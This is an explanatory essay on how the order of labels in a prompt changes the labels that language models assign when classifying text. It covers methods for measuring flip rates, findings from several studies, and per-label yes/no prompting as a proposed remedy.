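# Order bias when language models classify text, and asking about each label separately as a remedy

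## How a language model assigns a label, and where order enters

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, for example news stories by subject, tweets by whether they are offensive, or scientific papers by what they contribute. For a long time people did this by hand, or labelled a few thousand examples and trained a special-purpose program on them. A large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict how a text continues, can do this from a description alone. The user writes an instruction (the prompt) that names the categories, pastes in the text and reads the label from the answer.

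Researchers at Caltech name several groups that use language models to label text: platforms that flag harmful posts, social scientists who code interviews and open-ended survey answers, and AI researchers who use one model to judge another. All of them want the label to depend only on the text and the category definitions, but it can also depend on order. A model may label the same paper differently when the prompt lists the categories in a different order. When a model writes several labels in one answer, it also produces the later labels with the earlier ones already in its context. One proposed remedy is to ask a separate yes/no question about each label, so that no prompt contains more than one.

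### A paper abstract and three labels

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, used 816 biomedical papers from F1000, a service where scientists pick out papers they consider important and tag them by type of contribution. Li kept three of the tags: "new finding" (645 papers), "technical advance" (109) and "interesting hypothesis" (62). Li gave the abstracts to three sizes of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, and asked for each paper's main contribution.

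One of these papers is about health care in Oregon, where a state commission had drafted a ranked list of medical services. Critics objected that the draft favoured minor treatments over lifesaving ones. The paper attributes the dispute to a conflict between cost-effectiveness and the human urge to rescue people in danger. The expert label is "interesting hypothesis", though a sensible reader could choose "new finding". Order would probably matter most for borderline texts like this one.

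### From probabilities to a letter

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add to one:

*P*(next token is *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to logistic regression. The main differences are that the outcome has thousands of possible values instead of two, and that the model computes its own predictors from the text.

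Suppose the prompt lists the three labels as A, B and C and asks for one letter. After the Oregon abstract, a model might assign probabilities of 0.18 to A, 0.27 to B and 0.45 to C (invented numbers), with the remaining 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are −1.71, −1.31 and −0.80. Logarithms keep very small probabilities manageable, and exponentiating them recovers the probabilities. To compare the three letters only with each other, we can divide each probability by their sum, 0.90, which gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

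Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the answer is C. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer would be C in about 45 runs out of 100 and B in about 27. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, C's share among the three letters rises from 0.50 to about 0.66, and as the temperature nears 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. For reproducible labels, Fang and colleagues advise a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, but they warn that small differences between runs can remain for reasons such as server scheduling.

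Greedy decoding does not remove the effect of order, however. It will return C for the Oregon paper every time, even if the same model would just as reliably return the letter for another label when the labels are listed in a different order.

The program then looks up the label that the letter stands for. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the two usual methods of obtaining the letter. Where a model's probabilities are available, it uses the letter with the highest probability and ignores all other tokens. Where the provider returns only text, it uses the first token of the answer. Letters are convenient because each is normally a single token. The labels themselves are longer and may start with the same word: some of Li's example prompts use "new method", "new finding" and "new theory", which a program that looked only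 at the first word could not tell apart. If the prompt asks the model to reason before answering, the letter comes at the end, and its probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

### One label or several

The word "main" in Li's question makes the task single-label, so exactly one of the three labels must apply. Without it, the task would be multi-label, because a paper can introduce a new laboratory method and also report a finding made with it, and some papers will do none of the three things.

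The formula above suits single-label tasks better than multi-label ones. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, point out that when probabilities must add to 1, a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. A model that gives one label 0.6 has only 0.4 left for all the rest, even if two labels plainly apply. A multi-label task needs a separate probability for each label, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others.

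When a prompt asks for "all that apply", a model writes the labels one after another. The probability of the answer "technical advance, new finding" is the probability of the first label given the abstract, multiplied by the probability of the second given the abstract and the first. The Llama 3 models that Ma and colleagues examined tended to put nearly all the probability on a single label at each step, which the researchers interpreted as a series of single-label decisions.

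The problem of label order predates prompting. In multi-label classification, the correct labels form a set with no order, so anyone who trains a model to output them as a sequence has to choose one. *SGM* (2018) trained a purpose-built network to output label sequences, sorted from the most to the least common label in the training data.

### Listing order, option identifier and generation order

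People use "order bias" for at least three effects. The first comes from listing order, the order in which the labels appear in the prompt. The second comes from the option identifier, the letter or number attached to a label. A model may lean towards "A" or "C" wherever that letter appears in the list. The third comes from generation order, the order in which the model writes several labels in one answer, so it arises only in multi-label tasks.

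Listing order and identifier are easy to confuse because they normally move together: the second label on the list is also label B. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated them by reversing one, then the other, then both. Applied to the three contribution types, their scheme gives these lists:

| What changes | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
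| Nothing | A. Interesting hypothesis | B. Technical advance | C. New finding |
| Identifier only | C. Interesting hypothesis | B. Technical advance | A. New finding |
| Listing order only | C. New finding | B. Technical advance | A. Interesting hypothesis |
| Both | A. New finding | B. Technical advance | C. Interesting hypothesis |

The bottom row is what most people do when they shuffle the options, and if the label changes there, either the letter or the position could be responsible. (With three labels, reversing the list also leaves "technical advance" in the middle with the letter B. Rotating the list would move it.) The names in the literature do little to clarify this. Li's "option randomisation" changes both the letter attached to each label and the listing order, while Li's "position randomisation" keeps each letter with its label and changes only the order. Zheng and colleagues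 call the effect of the identifier "token bias" and the effect of the place in the list "position bias".

Listing order can affect the answer in part because of how these models process a prompt. Most current LLMs use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the first row of the table, the model processes "interesting hypothesis" without access to the other two labels, and it processes "new finding" with access to both labels before it. The answer comes after the whole list and can draw on all three labels, but how the model processed each one depended on its position. "Causal" here refers only to this restriction on attention, not to cause and effect in the world.

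How often order changes a label varies widely between models and tasks. Li altered the prompt in several ways, one of which negated the question instead of reordering anything, and found that roughly 5% to 25% of labels changed. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that between 0% and 2.4% of labels changed for a more recent model, gemma4-31b, on three small sets of texts.

### The parallel with surveys

Survey researchers found a similar order bias in people decades ago. People who read a list of answers tend to favour the ones near the top (a primacy effect), while people who hear the list over the telephone are more prone to favour the last option (a recency effect) because it is the easiest to recall. In 1991 Jon Krosnick attributed much of this to satisficing, in which respondents save effort by settling on the first answer that seems good enough.

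Li applies the idea to language models. This seems only partly right to me as practical advice, so it helps to consider the advice separately from the explanation.

The advice to shuffle the options and check whether the answer stays the same works whatever causes the order effect. Explaining the effect by analogy with people is less certain. A model does not tire or skim, and *GYROval* (2026) cautions that the human tendency to favor earlier options when reading and later ones when listening does not transfer directly to a program that processes text.

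Surveys also offer a precedent for asking about each label separately. A questionnaire can ask respondents to tick all the options that apply, or to answer yes or no to each one. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 experimental comparisons of the two formats among university students. Respondents endorsed an average of 4.1 options per question in the tick-all format and 5.0 in the yes/no format. In the web surveys, they took about two and a half times as long to answer the yes/no version. Among respondents who answered the tick-all questions quickly, options near the top of the list were ticked more often in eight of ten tests.

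More endorsements need not mean more accurate ones, because some people say yes to almost anything, a habit known as acquiescence. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) tried to avoid this problem by asking 4,581 American adults about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure, which people are more likely to hide than to invent. Yes/no questions still produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average than a tick-all list, but the ranking of the experiences hardly changed. The results on order effects were mixed. For questions about personal traits, the first item had a 14-point advantage over the last in the tick-all list and none in the yes/no version. For questions about unpleasant experiences, both formats favored earlier items by nearly the same amount.

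### Why a systematic shift is worse than random error

Random error scatters labels unpredictably, while systematic error pushes them in a consistent direction. Random error can also distort results. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, where the true slope of a regression line was 0.50, random error in the predictor shrank the estimate to 0.29. A systematic error, which added a constant to every value of the predictor, left the estimate at 0.49.

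But order effects are unlikely to be constant. If they mainly shift borderline texts towards whichever label the list order makes more likely, they change the share of each category, and may do so more for some kinds of text than for others. A larger sample does not remove this bias. Running the same prompt again averages out sampling noise but leaves the bias in place. Perhaps the clearest example is a model used as a judge. If it tends to prefer the first of two answers, and the developer always puts the new system's answer first, every repetition will be biased towards the new system.

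*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can label text consistently across repeated runs and still give different results when the task is designed differently. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 versions of the task, three times each. The versions varied in whether the model answered the two questions in separate calls or in one call, and in which order if in one call; whether tweets came singly or in batches of six; and whether the prompt asked for a confidence score. For the share of offensive tweets, sampling error gave a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way. Including differences between repeated runs raised the margin to 1.6 points, and including differences between versions raised it to 11.1. Order accounts for only part of this increase. Putting both questions in one call with offensive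 language first raised the measured share of offensive tweets by 2.7 points and of hate speech by 2.3, while batching lowered the share of offensive tweets by 5.9.

### The two formats

A joint prompt lists all the labels and asks the model to choose among them. For the running example, with wording adapted from Li's, it looks like this:

> Here is the abstract of a scientific paper: [abstract]
>
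> Which of these best describes its main contribution?
>
> A. Interesting hypothesis
> B. Technical advance
> C. New finding
>
> Reply with one letter.

Per-label elicitation, which Li calls independent probability assessment, asks about one label at a time, each in its own prompt:

> Here is the abstract of a scientific paper: [abstract]
>
> Is its main contribution a "technical advance"?
>
> Reply Yes or No.

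The user then asks the same question about "interesting hypothesis" and "new finding" in two more prompts, and records the probability of "Yes" for each. These prompts contain no list of labels, so there is no listing order to vary and no letter stands in for a label. The model may still be biased towards "Yes" whatever the label, much as acquiescence can bias survey answers.

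## Testing whether the order of the labels changes the answers

The basic test is to have a model label the same texts with the labels listed in at least two different orders, then count how many texts get a different label. It needs no expert labels, because it compares the model's answers only with each other. However, it is easy to get wrong, because a model's answers can vary a little even when the prompt stays the same, and a letter such as "C" stands for a different label once the list is reordered.

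### The procedure

1. Choose the orders. Reversing the list takes only one extra run, but with an odd number of labels it leaves the middle one in place. Rotating the list (ABC, BCA, CAB) puts each label in each position exactly once and takes as many runs as there are labels. Twelve labels have 479 million possible orders, so for long lists a few random ones have to do. *Maya a1* used every rotation for questions with up to five options and six random orders for questions with 12.
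2. Keep everything else the same: the texts, the model version, the wording, the temperature and any worked examples in the prompt. If the examples carry letters or numbers, those must change along with the list.
3. Translate every answer back into its label before comparing. In the original list of contribution types, "C" means "new finding", and in the reversed list it means "interesting hypothesis". A model that answers C both times has therefore changed its label, and a model that answers C and then A has not. If the model answers with the label itself, there is nothing to translate. Count answers that name no valid label separately for each order.
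4. Compute the flip rate and put a 95% Wilson interval around it (the formula follows below).
5. Run the original prompt a second time, unchanged, and compute the flip rate between the two identical runs. This is the noise floor. It is worth measuring even at temperature 0, which does not guarantee identical answers.
6. Compare the two flip rates with McNemar's test, which is designed for two yes/no measurements on the same texts.
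7. Compare how often the model uses each label under each order. This shows whether the flips roughly cancel or push the totals in one direction.

The flip rate, or share of texts whose label changes, will usually be higher across six label orders than between one order and its reverse, so it means little without the number of orders tested. Testing too few orders misses unstable texts. On Laya, a small classifier that *Maya a1* examines, two random orders revealed only about half of the 12-option questions whose answer changed somewhere among six orders.

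### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 200 biomedical abstracts by main contribution, once with the original list and once with the reversed list, and 32 labels change. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The flip rate *p* is 32/200, or 16%. The ends of the Wilson interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of texts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here they come to 11.6% and 21.7%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same range, but it breaks down when flips are rare. If none of 58 texts flips, it produces an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 6.2%.

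Suppose that 10 of the 200 labels change between two runs of the original prompt, a noise floor of 5%. The new order then accounts for roughly the remaining 11 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be due to chance, using only the texts that flip in one comparison but not the other. If 6 texts flip in both comparisons, then 26 flip only when the order changes and 4 flip only when the same prompt runs again. If order had no effect, each of these 30 texts would be equally likely to be in either group, and the chance of 26 or more being in the first group would be about 3 in 100,000.

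Comparing only the accuracy under each order can miss these changes. Of the 32 flips, 12 might turn a right answer into a wrong one, 12 might do the opposite, and 8 might replace one wrong label with another. Accuracy would then be the same under both orders, although nearly one text in six has a different label.

Cross-tabulating the two runs shows where the labels went:

| Label under the original order | Reversed: interesting hypothesis | Reversed: technical advance | Reversed: new finding | Total |
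|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting hypothesis | 15 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Technical advance | 4 | 31 | 3 | 38 |
| New finding | 15 | 3 | 122 | 140 |
| Total | 34 | 36 | 130 | 200 |

The share of texts labeled "interesting hypothesis" rises from 11% to 17%. Nineteen texts gained that label and seven lost it, and McNemar's test gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. This shift matters more than the flip rate to a researcher who wants to know how common such papers are. If 13 texts had gained the label and 13 had lost it, the flip rate would be no lower, but the share would have stayed at 11%.

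### Ten models on film reviews

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, the broadest recent measurement. In June 2026 they tested ten models from seven providers on 200 sentences from SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from "very negative" to "very positive". Each prompt listed the labels with the numbers 1 to 5, gave 25 worked examples and asked for a number only. In the reversed version, 1 meant "very positive" and 5 meant "very negative", and the numbers on the examples changed to match.

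The researchers ran the comparison once with greedy decoding and once with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. For the sampled version they also ran the same prompt twice to get a noise floor. The *p*-values come from a one-sided McNemar test of the last two flip rates in each row:

| Model | Greedy, labels reversed | Sampled, same prompt twice | Sampled, labels reversed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
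| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 5.0% | 16.5% | <0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | <0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 6.0% | 18.5% | <0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 6.0% | 18.5% | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 0.067 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 0.240 |
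| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.338 |

Under greedy decoding, reversing the order of the labels changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the labels assigned. For the six models at the top of the table, reversal changed between 5 and 12.5 percentage points more labels than a simple repeat did, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues call the bias universal, partly because every Wilson interval excludes zero. That argument is weak, because a Wilson interval excludes zero if the label of even one text changes, so the comparison with a repeat is more informative.

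The other four models are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues argue that these models are biased too, and that random sampling merely hides the effect. They reason that greedy decoding is deterministic, yet the models' greedy flip rates are well above zero. This may be right, but they did not repeat the greedy runs to check. They also sent all requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to different providers, and used its default settings for choosing the provider. Some of the greedy flips could therefore be noise.

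These four models also produced the most text hidden from the user, between 156 and 512 tokens per answer, even though the researchers had asked for a single number and had switched reasoning off or to a minimum. Hidden reasoning that differs from run to run could lead to different labels, which would explain why three of the four had the highest noise floors in the study. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 126 hidden tokens per answer and had a noise floor of only 4.5%.

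Reversing the labels changes both their order and which identifier each one has, so the flip rates combine the effects of the two. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, suggests that models learn from star ratings and similar text that a higher number is better. A prompt in which 5 means "very negative" conflicts with that pattern, which may cause some of the flips in the table. This conflict would not arise with labels that have no natural ranking, such as "technical advance" and "new finding".

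Wang and colleagues also kept the labels in the same order and moved the worked examples. Changing the order of the examples changed between 10% and 33% of the assigned labels, and moving some or all of the examples after the text changed between 13.5% and 61.5%. These rates count a label as changed if it differed under any of several arrangements, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for a single reversal. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples came after the text. Anyone who puts examples in the prompt should test their arrangement as well as the order of the labels.

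### Which features of the prompt matter

In a further experiment the same researchers changed one feature of the prompt or the model at a time. The starting point was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on five sets of 200 texts: two with five sentiment labels, one with three, and two yes/no tasks on hateful and offensive posts. On average, reversing the labels changed 12.7% of its answers, and its accuracy was 55.6%. The table gives the average change from that starting point, in percentage points:

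| Change | Label-order flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels merged into three | −16.3 | +25.0 |
| Five labels merged into two | −17.3 | +43.9 |
| A different model, Gemma4-12B | −7.0 | +13.4 |
| Identifiers such as "Option_1" instead of numbers | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| Letters instead of numbers | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| A question instead of a command | +4.0 | −3.6 |
| A statement that the labels form a scale | +5.0 | +2.8 |
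| No worked examples | +6.9 | +7.1 |
| The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| No list of labels in the instruction | +48.8 | −3.7 |
| Label names instead of numbers | +59.5 | +1.3 |

Merging the labels helped most, though the two merging rows cover only the five-label tasks. This makes sense because the model can't switch between "positive" and "very positive" on a borderline text once the two are one label. But part of the gain in accuracy is automatic, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with five labels and 50% with two. The smaller changes are less certain. For example, switching to letters raised the flip rate by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2.

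Leaving out the examples made the model more accurate but also more sensitive to label order, and the reasoning version of the model showed the same combination. A team that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one whose answers depend more on label order.

The rise of 59.5 points in the last row probably comes from an error in translating the answers back. If it were right, about 72% of the answers would have changed when the list was reversed, which would be alarming because label names are an obvious choice for a prompt.

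The supplement to the study gives a formula for translating numerical answers. With five labels, the program subtracts 1 from the answer under the natural order, and subtracts the answer from 5 under the reversed order. This works for numbers because 1 stands for opposite labels in the two prompts. If the model instead answered "very negative" both times, and the program turned those words into a 1 before applying the formula, it would record a flip even though the words mean the same in both prompts. The supplement describes no separate rule for label names.

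Another result from the study fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested four models on a prompt that combined label names with the minimal instruction, and all four appeared to flip on 82% to 84% of texts. The minimal instruction shown in the supplement doesn't list the labels. With label names on the examples, nothing in the prompt would depend on the order of the labels, so the flip rate should be close to zero.

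The size of the figure also fits the suspected error. Under that error, a perfectly stable model would appear to flip on every text except those it placed in the middle category. If its answers were evenly spread across the labels, that would be 80% of texts with five labels, 67% with three and 100% with two, or about 85% across the five sets. This is inferred from the description without checking the code, but the inference is strong enough that the 59.5-point figure is not a good reason to avoid label names.

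The 48.8-point rise from leaving out the list probably has a different cause. That version of the prompt never defined its number labels, so the model had to infer their meanings from the examples. When the examples used 5 for the most negative texts, the model may have kept to the usual meaning of 5. That would be a failure and a good reason to define the labels in the prompt, but it is not an effect of listing order.

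### Contribution types of biomedical papers

Li's study of the 816 F1000 papers used labels without a natural ranking, which avoids the problem of numbers with a built-in meaning. Li ran Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), at a temperature of 0 and with output limited to one token. Each model labelled every paper once with the original prompt and once with each of five altered prompts. Li counted a flip whenever the most probable label under an altered prompt differed from that under the original.

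Two of the altered prompts used what Li calls option randomisation, two used position randomisation, and one reversed the question. With the labels of the running example, the first two kinds look like this:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Interesting hypothesis | B. Technical advance | C. New finding |
| Option randomisation | A. Technical advance | B. New finding | C. Interesting hypothesis |
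| Position randomisation | B. Technical advance | C. New finding | A. Interesting hypothesis |

Only position randomisation keeps each letter with its label. The two altered lists in the table have the labels in the same order and differ only in their letters, so any difference between the model's answers to them would come from the letters.

In the reversed question, the model had to choose which pair of labels, such as "new method or new theory", was *not* the main contribution. A model can fail this version because it handles negation or paired labels badly, even if order never affects its answers.

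For the 8B model, between 10.5% and 25.4% of labels flipped, depending on the alteration. For the 405B model, the average was above 5%. Both figures include the reversed question, so they don't measure order bias alone. With 816 papers, sampling error is small. The Wilson interval around 25.4% runs from about 22% to 29%. A more serious gap is that Li did not run the original prompt a second time, which would have shown how many labels flip when the prompt stays the same.

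Flip rates differed widely between categories. "Interesting hypothesis", the rarest label, had the highest flip rates under most alterations at all three model sizes. "Technical advance" was also unstable, especially for the 8B model, while "new finding", by far the most common label, flipped least. Li suggests that models are less certain about rare or conceptually demanding categories. The data cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of conceptual difficulty, because the rarest of the three categories is also the most abstract.

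Li's comparison of flips with expert labels shows how gains and losses in accuracy can cancel. Among papers that the experts had tagged "new finding", labels that flipped were less accurate than labels that stayed the same. Among "interesting hypothesis" papers, the flipped labels were generally more accurate. This pattern could arise if a model tends to call everything a new finding. Its flips would then replace right answers with wrong ones among the real new findings, and correct some of the wrong answers among the rest.

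An overall flip rate is therefore not enough when a rare category matters. In the worked example above, 7 of the 22 texts first labeled "interesting hypothesis" lost that label when the list was reversed. That is 32%, twice the overall rate, but with so few texts the Wilson interval runs from 16% to 53%. A random sample of 200 F1000 papers would contain only about 15 that the experts had given that tag. A better test includes extra texts from the rare category and reports their flip rate separately.

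### Clear texts and uncertain ones

Some recent results are much lower. The figures for Gemma 4 31B in *Maya a1* amount to 3 flips in 246 texts, or 1.2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 3.5%. The test was stricter than reversing the order once, because it tried every rotation of three or five options and counted a text as unstable if the label changed even once.

But the texts were unusually easy. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each one to fit a given label, then labelled it without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded every text where the two labels differed, which removed 5 of 111 texts about sentiment, 18 of 100 about hardware failures and 32 of 90 support tickets. Gemma averaged between 96.6% and 99.4% accuracy on the rest. The filter removed many of the borderline texts on which order would be most likely to matter. The result therefore shows that order bias can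 be very small on clear cases, but not how the same model would do on ordinary data.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested this idea directly in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian with two possible answers each, and swapped the order of the answers. The questions came in three versions. The easiest included a passage that contained the right answer, and the next left the passage out. In the hardest, both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question, so a model had no sensible basis for choosing.

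When the models were given the passage, order made little difference to four of the five, which were between 1 and 2 percentage points more accurate when the right answer came first. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 94.0% with the right answer first and 84.6% with it second. Without the passage, it scored 66.2% and 28.8%, although part of that drop reflects a sharp rise in invalid answers. In the hardest version, it chose a given answer 64.8% of the time when that answer came first and 10.8% when it came second.

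(Accuracies are safer evidence here than the study's own consistency score. The published formula appears to compare the letters that the model chose in the two runs, and the description does not explain how they were translated back into answers.)

Labruna and colleagues describe the growth of the bias as exponential, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish that. The bias also grew less steeply for some models than for others. Without the passage, Gemma-3-12B's scores under the two orders still differed by no more than about 3 points. The general pattern is convincing, though, and it agrees with an older result. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the most and least favourable orders for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT, and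 linked them to the models' uncertainty between the top choices. They chose those orders using the right answers, so the gaps are an upper limit, larger than an ordinary shuffle would produce.

The direction of the bias was less predictable than its size. Labruna and colleagues also gave the models pairs of replies from an online debating forum and asked which was more persuasive. All five models favoured the second reply. When the reply that had changed someone's mind came first, Gemma-3-12B picked it 30.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% when it came second. But when asked to choose the more useful of two answers to a question, four of the five models favoured the first. A correction that assumes models always favour the first option would make some of these results worse.

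Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a similar result for classification, where models changed the label of ambiguous items nearly every time the prompt template or the category order changed. This is only weak support because the published figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

Differences in difficulty probably explain much of the gap between Gemma's 1.2% and the 8.5% to 19.5% on film reviews, where many sentences fall between two neighbouring labels. They may not explain all of it, because the models, the prompts and the kind of reordering also differed. A flip rate measured on someone else's texts is a poor substitute for a test on one's own. The test sample should resemble the data the model will label, including borderline texts. Almost any model will look stable on a sample of clear examples, such as those often used in coding manuals.

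### How human annotators react

People show order effects in surveys, so they may be no steadier than models when they label texts. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by giving people and five open models the same instructions, altered in the same ways. The prompts listed the label names without letters or numbers, so reversing the list changed only their order.

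For each text, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model and ten from people, with different people for each version of the instructions. They then compared the distributions of answers under the original and altered instructions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than flip rates. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Reversing the labels had a large effect on the models for such a small change. It produced divergences between 0.12 and 0.60 on three tasks (rating offensiveness, rating politeness and detecting irony). Alterations that the researchers had expected to be harmless, such as typos and synonyms, produced average divergences between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the model and task.

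When people rated offensiveness, reversing the labels gave a divergence of 0.32, compared with 0.18 to 0.48 for the models on the same texts. Most of the human divergence is probably chance, so it is weak evidence that people react to the reversal as the models do. With only ten answers per text, two groups of people will differ noticeably even if they read identical instructions. Adding the word "or" before the last label gave a human divergence of 0.31, and the human average over all the alterations, including trivial ones, was also 0.32.

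A statistical test that pooled all the texts found a difference between people's answers under the original and reversed lists (*p* < 0.05), but no difference from adding "or". Shuffling the labels in a task about emotions made no significant difference to people either. The researchers ran 18 such tests, and about one in 20 will cross that threshold by chance when there is no real difference, so the evidence that reversal affects human annotators is suggestive at best. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to label order than models are, which seems reasonable for the models they tested, none of which was newer than 2024.

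Label order can also affect the human labels used to check a model. Annotators usually see the labels in one fixed order. If that order influenced them even slightly, a model that sees the same order and is biased in the same direction would look slightly more accurate than it is. Shuffling the list for the annotators as well, as survey researchers do, avoids this problem with little extra work.

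## Why order changes the label

Order can affect a label both when a model processes the list in a joint prompt and when it writes several labels in one answer. Researchers understand the first effect better because they can edit a model's internals and check whether the effect goes away.

### How a model processes a list

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In the attention step of each layer, the new vector for token *i* is a weighted average of information from other tokens:

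*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* contributes, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ depends on how well tokens *i* and *j* match. Causal attention restricts the sum to token *i* and the tokens before it.

Take the joint prompt for the Oregon paper, with the abstract first, then the question and the three labels. The table shows which other labels each part of the prompt can draw on:

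| Part of the prompt | Original list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| "Interesting hypothesis" | None | "New finding", "technical advance" |
| "Technical advance" | "Interesting hypothesis" | "New finding" |
| "New finding" | "Interesting hypothesis", "technical advance" | None |
| Final token, which produces the answer | All three | All three |

Reversing the list therefore does more than rearrange three fixed items. The final token draws on all three labels either way, but the vectors it draws on are different. (Every label here can at least draw on the abstract. If the list came before the abstract, none of them could.)

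Label order also affects attention through position information, which models add because the attention formula alone doesn't account for the distance between tokens. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors used to match two tokens by an angle that grows with each token's position, so how well the tokens match depends partly on how far apart they are. In the original list, "interesting hypothesis" is the label furthest from the final token, and in the reversed list it is the nearest.

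Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that causal attention and position information are the only two parts of a standard language model that can produce position bias. The other parts apply the same operation to every token regardless of its position. This convincingly explains how the order of labels can affect the model's choice, but not which label a given order will favor.

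Some theoretical work predicts which parts of a prompt have the most influence. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal attention gives early tokens more influence in deep networks, because they feed into all the later ones and their influence builds up from layer to layer. Position encodings such as rotary encodings partly offset this by giving more weight to nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds a third factor, the share of each vector that a layer passes on unchanged, and finds that the combination often gives the beginning and end of a prompt more influence than the middle.

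These predictions are probably of limited use for a short list of labels. They were developed for long prompts, such as a question followed by 20 documents, whereas our three labels take up perhaps 20 tokens near the end of the prompt. They also can't easily explain why the same models mostly favoured the first option in one of Labruna and colleagues' tasks and the second in another. The architecture lets a model respond to order, but how it responds must also depend on what it has learned and on the task.

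### Position or letter

When option A is listed first, a model that picks it too often may be biased towards the letter A or towards the first position, and the two biases can look exactly the same. Zheng and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 exam questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

The scheme that Wei and colleagues used can tell the two apart, because it swaps the letters, the listing order or both. Their clearest results come from Winogrande, a set of questions with two options each. The table shows how often two Llama 2 models changed their answer after each swap:

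| Model | Letters swapped | Order swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

The 7B model nearly always chose the same position, whichever letter was there, while the 13B model nearly always chose the same letter, wherever it was. The two models differ very little in the last column, which corresponds to an ordinary shuffle. Both were right less than half the time on these two-option questions, so the content of the options had very little influence on their answers.

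More capable models were less extreme. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to listing order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons (three models on six tasks). For example, on a broad collection of exam questions, Gemini Pro changed 19% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 32% when the listing order was reversed. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

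Zheng and colleagues, who also tested a version of GPT-3.5, concluded instead that letters were the main cause. They measured the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer was A, then B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. An unbiased model would score close to zero. GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 on the exam questions with the usual list. It still scored 5.1 when the researchers assigned the letters to the options in random order, so that no letter went with a particular position. When they removed the letters and asked for the option's text, the score fell to 1.0.

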